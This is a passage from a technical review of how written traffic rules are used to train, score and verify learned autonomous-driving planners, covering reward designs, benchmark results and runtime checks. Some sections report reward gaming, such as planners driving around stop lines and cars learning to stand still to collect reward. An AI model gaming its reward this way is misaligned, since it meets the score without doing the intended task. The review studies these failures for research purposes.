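The final planner hit a parked car in two of 20 simulated approaches. All the earlier versions collided in about half, including one that already had the penalties and one that also halved the weight of imitation. The penalties had little effect in this test until imitation no longer counteracted them. In two of 20 scenes with a slow car ahead, the final planner was too aggressive and grazed the edge of the road while trying to pass.

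This method suits rules about overlap and distance, which a program can calculate directly from the planned positions. A smooth penalty for failing to yield is harder to write, because whether a car has failed to yield depends on who has priority and what the other driver does over several seconds.

### Teachers that score trajectories

A rule-based teacher can check a trajectory in a simulator, so its rules need not be smooth functions of the model's output. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Hydra-MDP*, used one to win a challenge on the NAVSIM benchmark. In NAVSIM, as Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, the planner plans once from a recorded scene. A simulator then follows the plan for a few seconds, and other road users do not react. The score resembles nuPlan's:

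PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

NC is the score for at-fault collisions, DAC for staying on the drivable area, EP for progress, TTC for time to collision, and C for comfort. As with nuPlan, papers usually multiply the result by 100.

Li and colleagues grouped 700,000 recorded trajectories into 8,192 typical ones, each four seconds long. For every training scene, a simulator tested all of these against the annotated positions of road edges and other road users, and gave each a separate score for every criterion. The model received only camera images and laser readings, and learned to predict these scores along with the trajectory a human would choose. When driving, it picks the trajectory with the best weighted combination of its predictions. Because the model then needs only sensor data, the simulator can use annotations during training that a car on the road would not have.

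A comparable model trained only by imitation scored 80.9. Learning the separate terms raised the score to 83.0, and better weights and a finer measure of progress raised it to 86.5. The share of drives that stayed on the drivable area rose from 89% to 96%. A student that learned only the overall score got 80.2, so the model benefited from learning which condition a trajectory had failed. But some of the gain is probably specific to this score, because the teacher used the same terms as the benchmark and Li and colleagues searched for the weights that worked best. The score also has no term for traffic lights. *Hydra-MDP++* (2025) later added one to the teacher, along with lane keeping and a broader measure of comfort.

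Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DriveDPO*, put the human example and the rule score into a single training target. They point out that a typical imitation loss treats stopping two metres early and two metres late as equally wrong, although only the second may hit the car in front. Their target gives each candidate trajectory a probability proportional to:

(similarity to the human trajectory)^w₁ × PDMS^w₂

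The exponents w₁ and w₂ set the importance of each part. A trajectory that causes a crash has a PDMS of zero, so its target probability is zero no matter how humanlike it is. A second stage trains the model on pairs of trajectories. The first trajectory in each pair has the best combined score, and the second is unsafe but close to either the first or the human trajectory. Training makes the first more likely and the second less likely.

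DriveDPO scored 90.0 on NAVSIM, where human drivers score 94.8. Yang and colleagues also list its success rate on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test in the CARLA simulator, as only 31%. A model can evidently learn to satisfy the rules over a few seconds of recorded traffic and still fail most drives in which its errors accumulate.

### Rewards computed from rules

Yang and colleagues use "post-training" for any refinement of a model after it has learned to imitate. Reinforcement learning is now a common way to do this, partly because the reward can be any number a program can compute from the trajectory. Yang and colleagues say that rule-based rewards are easy to compute and reproducible but often miss finer points, such as whether the car yielded at the right moment.

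Many of these systems use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model proposes several trajectories for one scene, and a program gives each a reward R. Training then makes the better ones more likely, in proportion to their advantage:

advantage = (R − average R of the group) / standard deviation of R in the group

In *ExploreVLA*, Sheng (2026) raised a model's NAVSIM score from 88.5 after imitation learning to 90.2 by continuing training with PDMS as the reward. Most of the gain came from staying on the drivable area and making more progress. Sheng also found that about 99% of the sampled trajectories already scored above 0.6 out of 1. If all the trajectories sampled for a scene score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that scene.

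Dividing by the standard deviation causes a different problem. Suppose three of four trajectories score 0.90 and the fourth crashes and scores 0. The crash gets an advantage of about −1.73, and the other three get about +0.58 each. If the fourth had scored 0.89 because of slightly rough braking, the advantages would be the same. *Plan-R1* (2025) identifies this as one reason standard GRPO learns too little from rare safety violations, and changes the calculation to preserve the absolute size of the reward. In this example, leaving out the division gives the crash an advantage of −0.675 and the rough braking −0.0075.

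A reward must also give the model some guidance before a rule is broken. *MTA-RL* (2026) uses a term that depends on the car's speed and its distance from a red light, stop sign or pedestrian, to encourage early braking. In *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026), similar rewards tied to distance did not produce consistent compliance. The framework therefore adds an imaginary vehicle ahead, which lets the planner stop for a rule the same way it stops behind a car.

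Temporal logic can also supply rewards. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) uses formulas to define driving behaviours in a simple highway simulator. A reward machine, a small diagram of states and transitions, attaches a reward or penalty to each transition. Engineers can change these values to prioritise one behaviour over another.

### The Highway Code as a reward

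*Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (Dagda, Asodia and colleagues, 2026) turns parts of the UK Highway Code into a reward. It uses a vision-language-action model (VLA), which builds on a vision-language model to output driving actions. The model receives a camera image, the car's speed and other readings, and a navigation instruction. It outputs throttle and steering, with an explanation in words.

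The model first learned by imitation from about 20,000 CARLA images. The "expert" in these recordings was itself a rule-based program that followed a route and reacted to red lights and obstacles. In the second stage, the model proposed four actions for each image, and a separate program checked them against three rules:

- **Speed (Rule 125).** The program finds a speed threshold for each of the road layout, nearby road users, weather and visibility. The car must stay below the lowest.
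- **Following distance (Rule 126).** The program multiplies a normal stopping distance by the largest of several factors, for traffic, visibility, road surface and vehicle. The gap must be at least this long.
- **Road-user priority (Rule H).** If the car must yield, for example to a pedestrian on a zebra crossing, it has to start slowing down.

To see which rules apply, a second vision-language model reads facts such as "wet road" or "pedestrian crossing" from the image. This model is frozen, meaning that training does not change it. A logic program derives the thresholds from those facts. A simple model of vehicle motion, which ignores tyre slip, then projects each proposed action a short time ahead. Each rule scores +1 if the projected motion keeps it, −1 if it breaks it, and 0 if the rule doesn't apply. With n applicable rules, the reward is:

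rule reward = (sum of the scores) / n + 0.05 × (number of rules kept) / n

total reward = rule reward − squared deviation from the expert's action

Suppose all three rules apply and an action keeps two of them and breaks one. The scores add up to 1, so the rule reward is 1/3 + 0.05 × 2/3, or about 0.37. If the throttle differs from the expert's by 0.2 and the steering by 0.1, the deduction is 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05, and the total is about 0.32. An action that keeps all three rules gets 1.05 before the deduction, which is 0.68 more than the first action's rule reward. That difference would outweigh a throttle error of up to about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the rules usually count for more than copying the expert.

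The reward contains no rule hierarchy, so breaking any rule lowers it by 2.05 / n, where n is the number of rules that apply. Failing to slow for a pedestrian therefore lowers the reward by 2.05 when no other rule applies and by 0.68 when all three do. Driving slightly above the speed threshold lowers it by the same amounts.

Dagda and colleagues compared three training methods: GRPO, as described above; GDPO, which normalises the rule reward and the imitation penalty separately; and Dr. GRPO, which leaves out the division by the standard deviation. They tested the trained models on about 3,600 images held out from training.

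| Measure | Imitation only | GRPO | GDPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rule pass rate | 92.9% | 97.3% | 97.4% | 97.6% |
| Speed score | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Following-distance score | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Road-user priority score | −1.00 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Average throttle error | 47.4% | 21.2% | 20.8% | 19.2% |

The rule scores range from −1 to 1 and cover only the images in which the rule applies. The three methods' overall pass rates are too close to rank them, since each rate varied by about half a percentage point between training runs.

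Road-user priority improved most. After imitation alone, the model never slowed when it had to yield. All three methods sharply cut priority violations in the first three passes through the training data. With GRPO and GDPO, the violation rate then stayed between 10% and 35% with frequent spikes, so the model periodically lost behaviour it had learned. With Dr. GRPO, the rate stayed close to zero. This fits the explanation in *Plan-R1*. But GRPO and GDPO also had a term that kept the model close to its imitation-trained version, which never yielded, so the experiment can't separate the two possible causes.

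Following distance remained difficult with every method. Violations during training fluctuated between 8% and 16% without a clear trend. Dagda and colleagues attribute this to the influence of other vehicles, which the model doesn't control. The scoring may also have contributed, because four similar actions lead to almost the same gap a moment later. Often all four will pass or all will fail, and the rule reward then gives the model nothing to compare. A score of −1 also doesn't show how much too short the gap was, unlike the robustness value from temporal logic.

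These results are good evidence that a rule reward can change which actions a model proposes. They are much weaker evidence of how well it would drive, because the test was offline (open-loop) and used simulated data. The same program also supplied the training reward and scored the test.

The comparison with imitation alone also favors the rules, because the imitation-trained model had a throttle error of 47% and the second stage included 15 more passes through the data with a penalty for departing from the expert. Dagda and colleagues did not train a version with that penalty but without the rules, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the rules.

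An ablation using Dr. GRPO removed one rule at a time, and the reported conclusion was that each rule mainly teaches the behaviour it covers. That holds for following distance, where violations rose from 5.9% to 8.0% without the rule. It is less convincing for priority, where violations rose from zero to 6.1% without the priority rule, but also to 5.4% without the speed rule and 4.4% without the distance rule. Either the rules support each other or the zero-violation result is sensitive to changes in the reward.

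### Reward gaming and wrong facts

A model can raise its reward in ways its designers did not intend, which researchers call reward gaming. The self-play planners in Tartu did this by driving around stop lines. Yang and colleagues warn that a model may raise a combined score by exploiting one easy component without driving any better overall.

In the Highway Code experiment, slowing down is an easy way for the model to do better on all three rules. The reward has no term for making progress, so only the penalty for departing from the expert discourages needless braking. The Dr. GRPO model braked in 38.7% of straight driving and accelerated in 4%, compared with about 30% and 10% for the other two methods. The extra braking may be sensible caution, but an offline test can't show whether the car would hold up traffic. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving*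 addresses the problem directly by making the penalty for unnecessary stops as large as the reward for correct ones.

The way a score is calculated can also create loopholes. In *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a benchmark score based on human ratings of up to three trajectories per scene. The score depends only on the car's position after three and five seconds, so a model could stray from the rated trajectories in between. It also counts only the best match with a rated trajectory, so a model could learn to aim for whichever is easiest. For training, Lu and colleagues checked the position every second and averaged over the rated trajectories, giving more weight to the better ones. They kept the original score for testing. Rule-based scores need the same precautions because they also check a trajectory at chosen moments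 and combine several results into one number.

Some designers add a trained model's ratings to the reward to cover what the rules omit, such as laws that nobody has encoded. *DriveReward* (2026) tests a reward that combines PDMS with ratings of legality and of how well the car follows its driving command. But the ratings can be wrong, and a planner trained on them may learn to exploit the errors.

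Even a correct rule produces the wrong reward if the facts are wrong. If the vision-language model in the Highway Code experiment misses a pedestrian, the priority rule isn't triggered, and an action that ignores the pedestrian isn't penalized. The test doesn't reveal the error because the same model supplies the facts there too.

On roads labelled icy, the pass rate for the speed rule rose from 43.6% to 100%, one of the largest improvements. But Dagda and colleagues collected their data in clear and rainy weather, so the vision-language model probably mislabelled some wet roads as icy. If so, the planner learned to slow down because of those errors. Li and colleagues avoided this problem in Hydra-MDP by giving the teacher annotated scenes. Dagda and colleagues could also have measured how often the extracted facts were wrong by comparing them with the true facts, which CARLA can supply.

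### What remains of the rule after training

The central weakness of all these methods is that, after training, the rule is only a tendency in the model's weights. Nobody can inspect the weights to find the condition "gap > d", or to see whether training has turned it into something slightly different, such as "brake when the car ahead looks large". Manas and Paschke note that planners trained by reinforcement learning are hard to verify because their workings are opaque.

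Engineers can test such a tendency but cannot guarantee it. The Dr. GRPO model never broke the priority rule in the test images where it applied. But even if the rule had applied in all 3,600 images, and the images had been independent, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,200 (at 95% confidence). A car in a busy city could meet 1,200 pedestrians in a few days.

Changing the rule also means retraining the model, which may disturb other behaviour, as the lapses in yielding under GRPO and GDPO suggest. Hydra-MDP is a partial exception, because engineers can read its separate predictions for collisions and road edges and change the weight given to each without retraining. But these predictions are still the model's own estimates, and adding a new rule requires a new teacher and more training.

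Bansal and colleagues suggested in 2018 that a planner could strictly obey limits such as maximum speed if engineers also restricted its output while the car drives. In *SafeAuto* (2025), Zhang, Yang and colleagues combined training with a check of this kind. They fine-tuned a vision-language model to describe the car's next action and predict its speed and course. A separate network of logical formulas then checks the proposed action.

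GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, helped extract these formulas from the California Driver Handbook. Each formula has a weight learned from real and simulated examples. Every formula that an action satisfies multiplies the action's relative probability by e^weight. Suppose "do not accelerate at a red light" has weight 3 and "do what the driving model proposes" has weight 1. If the model proposes accelerating at a red light, stopping is e³ / e¹, or about 7.4, times as probable as accelerating. The network selects stopping, and the program queries the driving model again with that advice. Engineers can read the formulas and change them without retraining the driving model.

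On BDD-X, a dataset of real driving videos with descriptions, the full system reduced the rate of rule-breaking actions from 11.6% to 4.5%. Most of the reduction came from training. A loss better suited to predicting numbers brought the rate down to 8.4%, and giving the model similar past scenes as examples brought it to 5.9%. The rule check accounted for the remaining 1.4 percentage points, but explicit knowledge also helped find the similar scenes. The model named the right action in about 91% of cases when the search used yes-or-no facts such as "stop sign present", and in about 60% without them.

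Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the check depends on how well the software extracts these facts. It also depends on how much of the law the formulas contain. On DriveLM, a second dataset, the check cut violations from 1.03% to 0.75%, but the red-light formula for that dataset forbids only driving fast. A model that drove through a red light at normal speed would satisfy it.

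## Does explicit knowledge make training and building cheaper?

Zhu and colleagues hoped that combining data and knowledge would make training and implementation more efficient, but they did not measure the efficiency of either. A more efficient method could need less data, less computing power for training, less of the engineers' time, or less computation in the car. A method can easily reduce one of these and increase another.

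A fair test is to train the same model with and without explicit knowledge and compare the resources each version needs to reach the same score. Few studies do this. Most report that adding knowledge raises the score with the same training data, as Hydra-MDP does with its rule-based teacher. That is a benefit, but it doesn't show how much data the rules could replace.

### Fewer useless trials

A model trained by reinforcement learning spends much of its practice on actions no driver would consider. With action masking, a program works out which actions are acceptable before each step, and the model can choose only among those.

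In *Evolutionary Decision-Making and Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2024), Yuan, Huang and colleagues used this idea at Tongji University to train a model that chooses lanes on a simulated three-lane road. Whenever the model chose a new lane, a conventional planner checked whether the car could move there within limits on distance, speed and acceleration. If it couldn't, the car stayed in its lane. The reward needed only a term for speed because the planner handled safety. In slow traffic, the car had no collisions throughout training and learned to drive about 10 km/h faster than the vehicles around it. But Yuan and colleagues did not train the same model without the check, so their results give no estimate of how much training data the check saved.

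*Autonomous Driving using Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compares training with and without a safety supervisor. The model had no collisions in training with the supervisor, while 8.6% of training rounds ended in a crash without it. The supervisor made training safer and steadier but did not clearly shorten it, since both versions levelled off at almost the same reward after about 800 rounds.

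*Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) reports a clearer reduction in training time. The researchers trained the same kind of model in the CARLA simulator with different sets of steering commands. One version could jump to any of 11 steering positions at each step. Another could change the current position only slightly, as a real driver would. The restricted version began to converge after about a million steps, roughly twice as fast as the first, and completed its drives about as often. This restriction reflects knowledge about steering, and the experiment did not test knowledge of traffic law. However, the paper also describes earlier work in which masks that banned overtaking on the right and cutting off faster traffic sped up learning on a motorway merge.

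Masks can also remove experience that the model needs. *Elements of Effective Deep Reinforcement Learning towards Tactical Driving Decision Making* (2018) compares a mask that bans some lane changes at low speed with a stricter one that also bans entering the oncoming lane or a cycle lane. The stricter mask improved the success rate more, but it made the car drive more slowly and required more information about the road layout. A model trained under this mask would get no practice at passing the stopped lorry. *Safe and Psychologically Pleasant Traffic Signal Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports the same trade-off for traffic lights, where adding rules to the mask made training faster and more stable but the controller less flexible.

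### Denser feedback

A model may drive for a long time before a reward shows whether an early decision was good. Designers can shorten this delay by using hand-written rules to calculate a desired speed, position and heading at every step, and rewarding the model for staying close to these values. Roach, a well-known planner for CARLA, learned from a reward of this kind.

In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) trained the same learning algorithm with Roach's reward and with a much simpler one. Under the simple reward, the car gets points for each bit of the route it completes, with fewer points while it is speeding or breaking another minor rule, and the drive ends after a collision or a red-light violation. They also varied the mini-batch size, which is the number of samples the algorithm averages over for each weight update. The table gives the average driving score out of 100,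 which combines route completion with penalties for infractions.

| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach, with step-by-step guidance | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL, mainly route completion | 21 | 38 |

The guidance added 13 points with small batches but badly hurt performance with larger ones. On many routes, the model trained with larger batches learned to stay still, because a stationary car keeps a good position and heading. Even with small batches, the Roach reward sometimes taught the car to wait at green lights, since standing still at a red light earned the full reward for correct speed.

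For a fixed amount of data, the best result with the simple reward was at least as good as the best with guidance. Large batches also make it practical to run many simulators in parallel. Jaeger and colleagues increased training from 10 million to 300 million samples, and the score rose from 31 to 64. Detailed guidance may still suit a team limited to a small training run, but it seems a poor choice for a team that can do a large one.

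This is evidence against using knowledge to prescribe how to drive at each moment, which Roach's reward does in addition to defining what the car should achieve and avoid. If those prescriptions are poor, the model learns to follow them anyway. CaRL's reward leaves them out but still has written penalties for red lights, speeding and collisions, and Jaeger and colleagues did not test a version without these penalties.

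Da Col, Igl and colleagues (2026) found in *OPTED* that denser feedback can help when it measures progress. Planners whose only positive reward came from reaching the goal drove 2.66 km per collision or departure from the road. Planners of the same design that also earned reward for progress along the route drove 3.74 km. However, the route was the recorded path of a human driver, so the additional feedback came partly from data.

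### Examples from a rule-based expert

A rule-based planner can also drive in a simulator to produce examples for a model to imitate, including recoveries from mistakes, which recordings of human driving rarely contain. *SimScale* (2025) perturbs recorded trajectories to create unfamiliar situations. A program then generates a trajectory that either returns to the human path or follows a newly planned one, and the model trains on these scenes together with real ones.

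Such experts can appear more capable than their rules alone make them. The rule-based expert PDM-Lite scored 73 in the CARLA tests by Jaeger and colleagues, nine points more than CaRL. But PDM-Lite gets the type and settings of each upcoming hazard directly from the simulator, which no perception system could provide. A model trained to imitate PDM-Lite scored 62 without this information. These scores don't show how much of PDM-Lite's performance came from its written rules and how much came from the simulator's information.

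Da Col and colleagues provide a better comparison. They further trained two camera-based driving models, TransFuser and VaVAM, on the same scenes and with the same budget, but with different examples to copy. They then tested the models on 441 other scenes, reconstructed from real drives. A drive scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays too far from the human driver's path. Otherwise, its score depends on its progress.

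| Further training | TransFuser | VaVAM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.5% | 3.9% |
| Copying human recordings | 12.8% | 25.2% |
| Driving itself, with a hand-written recovery rule | 32.9% | 30.7% |
| Driving itself, with a trained teacher | 41.8% | 37.1% |

If the model's plan departs from the human path by more than 3 metres, the simple recovery rule returns the car to that path over the next two seconds. Training with this rule beat copying the human recordings by 20 points for one model and by about 5 for the other. Some of the gain must come from practising in situations that the model's own errors created, and the experiment does not separate that from the effect of the rule. The trained teacher did better than the rule, which Da Col and colleagues report often produced poor or unsafe examples.

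### Teachers with perfect information

The teacher in OPTED is a planner trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator without images. It receives the exact position of every road user and lane edge, which is called privileged information because a car on the road has to estimate these positions from its sensors. Simulating positions takes far less computation than rendering camera images, so the teacher can do its trial and error in this simulator. The camera-based student then drives in a simulator with images, and at each moment the teacher supplies the trajectory it would have chosen.

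In a separate experiment, where teacher and student received the same information, Da Col and colleagues measured how much training the teacher saved. They trained the same initial student in two ways. With the teacher's help, it reached 95% of the teacher's score after 6,800 simulated drives. With reinforcement learning alone, it needed 6.2 million, about 900 times as many.

This is the largest saving in any of these studies, and it came from copying a competent driver instead of discovering good driving by trial and error. Explicit knowledge doesn't explain it, because both students relied on the same written reward, one through the teacher's training and the other directly. Privileged information doesn't explain it either, because the teacher had none in this experiment. The teacher had already needed 22 million drives, so the total amount of practice went up.

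Privileged information lets most of that practice take place in the simulator that needs less compute. In the camera experiments, eight H100 GPUs needed 524 seconds to simulate 32 drives of 20 seconds each. At that speed, 6.2 million nine-second drives would take about a year and a half, and 6,800 would take about 14 hours.

*DriveZero* (2026), from the carmaker Xiaomi, uses a similar teacher but trains its student on recorded images, without letting it drive in a simulator. On the NAVSIM benchmark, the student scored 93.92 when it copied human trajectories and 93.61 when it copied the teacher's. It scored 94.41 when the training data also included the teacher's trajectories towards other destinations in the same scenes. Each recording contains only the route the human took, but the teacher can produce several from the same starting point, which makes the recording more useful. The experiment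 doesn't show how many recordings these extra trajectories could replace.

DriveZero's teacher also learned from a reward with written terms for collisions, leaving the road, lane position, speeding, comfort and time to collision. Two further experiments with this type of teacher help to separate the effect of scene information from that of rules. Adding the state of the traffic lights to the planner's input raised its nuPlan score in all six test settings, by 0.3 to 1.9 points. Adding a reward for obeying red lights reduced violations, which nuPlan does not measure, from 3.88% to 2.03%, but lowered all six scores by 1.2 to 3.1 points. It also did not reduce the resources needed for training.

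The computing bills for these systems are as follows. The GPUs differ in speed, so the last column is only a rough guide.

| Model trained | Hardware and time | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| CaRL planner | 8 A100 GPUs, 1 week | about 1,340 |
| DriveZero teacher | 96 GPUs, 21 hours | about 2,020 |
| DriveZero student, largest version | 16 H20 GPUs, 38 hours | about 610 |
| OPTED teacher | 1 RTX 4090 GPU, 30 hours | 30 |
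| OPTED student (VaVAM) | 8 H100 GPUs, 17 hours | about 140 |

All five models depend on some written rules in a reward or a score. None has a counterpart trained to the same standard without those rules, so the table cannot show how much they saved.

### The learner driver's 20 hours

Zhu and colleagues say an adult learner needs 20 hours of training, which is very little compared with billions of simulated steps. They credit common sense for the difference. They cite no source for the 20-hour figure, which must vary between countries.

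The comparison leaves out most of the learner's preparation. An 18-year-old has spent years judging distances, crossing roads and watching other people drive. Learners also study the rules at home, and many practise with relatives between lessons. An instructor explains mistakes in words and can brake before they cause a crash. The driving test also sets a low standard, since new drivers keep learning for years after they pass.

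How much driving OPTED needs depends on whether earlier training is counted. Its student needed 6,800 drives of nine seconds each, or 17 hours in total, slightly less than the human figure. But the student had already learned from about 200 hours of human recordings, and the teacher had practised for more than six years of simulated time. Similarly, Cornelisse and colleagues needed only 30 minutes of human driving because their planner also learned from large amounts of self-play.

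The human example is therefore good evidence that prior experience makes learning faster, but weak evidence that written rules do. Most of what an adult brings to the first driving lesson is skill in seeing and predicting, which nobody has written down. A learner can read the highway code in a few evenings, but only because they can already recognise a junction. Yuan and colleagues liken their lane-change check to a novice who abandons a manoeuvre after realising it would cause a collision. The description is fair, but the novice relies on judgement, while the car relies on formulas that engineers wrote.

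### Computation in the car

*A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* notes that production cars have limited computing power. A planner that is cheap to train may therefore still be too slow to use. Knowledge used only during training, such as OPTED's teacher or CaRL's reward, adds no computation while driving because the car never runs it.

Jaeger and colleagues timed several planners on the same computer. On nuPlan, CaRL took 14 milliseconds per step, the rule-based PDM-Closed took 104, and PLUTO, a learned planner with rule-based scoring, took 237. But two learned planners without such rules took 107 and 138 milliseconds. CaRL is fast mainly because its network is small, with about 2 million parameters. All of these planners receive a finished description of the scene, so the times exclude the time needed to interpret camera images.

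DriveZero's teacher can choose actions in two ways. Normally it executes the action its network ranks highest. In a second mode, it samples 64 actions, simulates each for five steps, and rates the results with the written reward and a learned estimate of what happens afterward. The second mode raised the average nuPlan score from 93.01 to 93.57 without retraining. That gain is small for 64 simulated futures per decision, though the GPU can process them as a batch, and only part of it comes from the written reward, since the learned estimate also contributes.

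Adding a physical limit can improve driving more than training does, with much less work. OPTED's VaVAM model does not receive the car's current speed, and on fast roads it often planned to slow down more sharply than the car could. The program that turned the plan into steering and braking limited braking but not sideways acceleration, so it made the car swerve. Da Col and colleagues added a limit on the two combined, which reflects the grip of the tyres. The model's score rose from 37.1% to 50.6% with no further training, a bigger improvement than the trained teacher had achieved over copying human recordings. A larger model that does receive the current speed gained almost nothing from the limit, so the limit mostly made up for the missing input.

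### The engineers' time

The swerving also shows that running two kinds of software together creates extra work. The learned model and the hand-written controller each worked as designed. The fault lay in the assumptions built into each about the other, and somebody had to trace it. OPTED's two simulators caused a smaller problem of the same sort, because incompatible data formats made 21 of the 441 test scenes unusable in the second simulator.

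Writing the rules takes time too. The German motorway project involved four organisations, left more than a third of its rules incomplete, and covers only motorways in one country. A carmaker that sells in 20 countries would have to repeat the work for each and keep every version up to date. Physical limits and safe-distance formulas transfer much better between countries.

Rules also need tuning because they affect each other. When Yuan and colleagues shortened the desired gap to the car ahead from 25 metres to 15, the lane-choosing model learned faster and ended up driving slightly faster. In DriveZero, adding one reward for red lights changed the results in every test setting. An engineer who adds a rule therefore has to test the whole system again. Expert planners such as PDM-Lite need special rules for each type of hazard. Jaeger and colleagues consider this workable for the few types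 in CARLA but unrealistic for the long tail of rare hazards.

Learned systems also need plenty of engineering, so it would be unfair to count only the labour that goes into written rules. CARLA could take up to a minute to reset between drives, so Jaeger and colleagues had to build a faster version of its test environment before they could train at scale. Entering a new country also means collecting new recordings or building new maps. A written rule can save work later, since correcting it needs no retraining.

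### A judgement on each cost

**Data.** Explicit knowledge can reduce the amount of practice a model needs. In one simulator, limits on steering roughly halved it. There is less controlled evidence for traffic rules, and most of it concerns safer practice or higher scores rather than less practice. None of these studies measured how many hours of recorded driving a written traffic rule can replace.

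Trained teachers and simulators that don't use images reduce training compute the most. Written rules help define what the teacher learns, but nobody trained the OPTED or DriveZero teachers without those rules to test whether the rules shorten training. Step-by-step guidance from rules is more likely to hinder learning as training scales up.

A hybrid system probably costs more to build and maintain than a learned model or a rule-based system alone, especially if it has to work in many countries. This is a judgement based on the amount of engineering work involved, since none of the studies recorded working hours for comparable systems with and without rules.

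Knowledge used only in training adds no computation in the car, and applying a simple physical limit adds almost none. Simulating and scoring many candidate trajectories adds more. The published timings compare planners with different networks, so they don't isolate the time the rules add.

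## How can rules check or choose a trajectory while the car drives?

A planner replaces its trajectory several times a second, and software can apply written rules each time before the car acts on the new plan. The software can reject an unsafe trajectory, choose the best of several, steer a generative model while it produces a trajectory, or slightly correct the final command. None of these methods changes the learned model's weights.

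### Rejecting unsafe proposals

A verifier is a separate check that rejects a proposed trajectory if it breaks a stated condition. The car then needs a fallback, a simple manoeuvre such as braking to a stop. Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *SafetyNet*, tested this arrangement on public roads with a planner that had learned by imitating 300 hours of human driving. Each new trajectory had to pass three groups of checks:

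- **Physics.** Acceleration, steering and the rate at which they change had to stay within limits found in tests of the real car.
- **Law.** The trajectory could not run a stop sign or red light, violate another driver's right of way or leave the road.
- **Collisions.** It could not touch the predicted position of another road user, or come too close in distance or time.

The car followed any trajectory that passed. If one failed, a program generated simple trajectories along the lane that held a speed, kept a distance or made an emergency stop. It ran the same checks on these and chose the passing trajectory closest to the learned one.

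| Events per 1,000 simulated miles | Learned planner alone | With checks and fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Falling well behind the human driver | 213.9 | 277.0 |

Without the checks, the learned planner had a collision about every 11 miles. It cut corners and tended to treat buses as car-sized. With the checks on, even planners trained on less than 50 hours of driving had very few collisions, which suggests that the low rate is due more to the checks than to the planner. The checks also made the car more cautious, and it fell well behind the human driver 30% more often.

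The team then drove more than 150 miles in San Francisco with a safety driver on board. The fallback controlled the car about 7.9% of the time. The road test shows that the arrangement works in a real car, but it was too short to confirm how safe it is, because a drive of that length would produce less than one collision at the simulated rate.

The newer *TrafficSignBench* adds written constraints, such as hard braking before a stop line, to planners whose weights stay fixed. In simulation, the planners obeyed the traffic sign and reached their destination in 2.9% to 9.0% of drives without the constraints, and in 64% to 80% with them. CaRL, the planner with the simple reward, rose from 2.9% to 80.0%. These results are a best case because the simulator supplied the applicable rule, whereas a real car has to recognise the sign first.

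### Scoring many proposals: PDM-Closed

A verifier can only accept or reject what it receives. PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner that gets stuck behind obstacles, instead generates a range of trajectories and picks the best. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, describe how it works:

1. A search through the map finds the lanes that lead to the destination and extracts their centre line.
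2. The planner predicts where other road users will be, assuming that each keeps its current speed and direction.
3. It applies the Intelligent Driver Model with five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit. It does this on the centre line and one metre to either side, which gives 5 × 3 = 15 proposals, each four seconds long.
4. It simulates how the car's controller would actually follow each proposal.
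5. It scores the simulated results with a formula close to nuPlan's and selects the highest.
6. If even the best trajectory leads to a collision within two seconds, the car makes an emergency stop.

On a road with a limit of 50 km/h, the target speeds are 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 km/h. If a cyclist is riding near the kerb, the selected proposal might be the 30 km/h one that runs a metre further from the kerb.

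Dauner and colleagues removed parts of the planner to find out what each contributed. The full version scored 92 on nuPlan with reactive traffic. It scored 89 without the sideways variation, 88 without the range of speeds and 86 without the forecast. The forecast is crude, since it assumes a constant speed and direction that no driver holds for long, but it contributed more than either kind of variation and took almost no extra time.

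The planner gets stuck behind a stopped lorry because a shift of one metre is enough to pass a cyclist but not a lorry. Scoring can also make driving worse. Hallgarten and colleagues found that PDM-Closed did worse than the plain Intelligent Driver Model when pedestrians stepped into the road, with a score of 48 compared with 66. They note that PDM-Closed looked only two seconds ahead when it compared speeds. In one scene, it avoided the pedestrians by swerving around them at high speed.

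### Mosaic: two planners, one verifier and one score

Adding a learned planner widens the range of proposals. Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026), in *Mosaic*, combined PDM-Closed with FlowDrive, a planner that learned from recorded driving to generate trajectories. They used a version of FlowDrive that already includes some rule-based post-processing. At every time step, Mosaic does the following:

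1. Each planner proposes a trajectory.
2. A shared verifier rejects any proposal that would cause an at-fault collision within two seconds. It uses the same constant-speed forecast as PDM-Closed.
3. A score ranks the proposals that remain, and the car follows the better one.
4. If the verifier has rejected both, the car brakes in a straight line at 8 m/s².

Each planner originally had its own collision check, which worked only below 5 m/s (18 km/h) and braked at about 4 m/s². Mosaic switches these checks off. Its harder braking matters because the verifier looks only two seconds ahead. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), the car travels 40 metres in that time. It needs about 49 metres to stop with the old braking and 25 with Mosaic's.

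The score is:

score = K × D × R × G × (5P + 7T + 2C) / 14

P, T and C stand for progress, time to collision and comfort, each between 0 and 1. To calculate T, the program finds how soon the car would hit something if it kept its current speed and direction, counts at most three seconds, and divides by three. The four multipliers are:

- **K (collisions):** falls from 1 toward 0 as the car's outline overlaps more with another object in an at-fault collision.
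- **D (drivable area):** the share of simulated positions that are on the road.
- **R (direction):** 1, 0.5 or 0, depending on how far the car drives against traffic.
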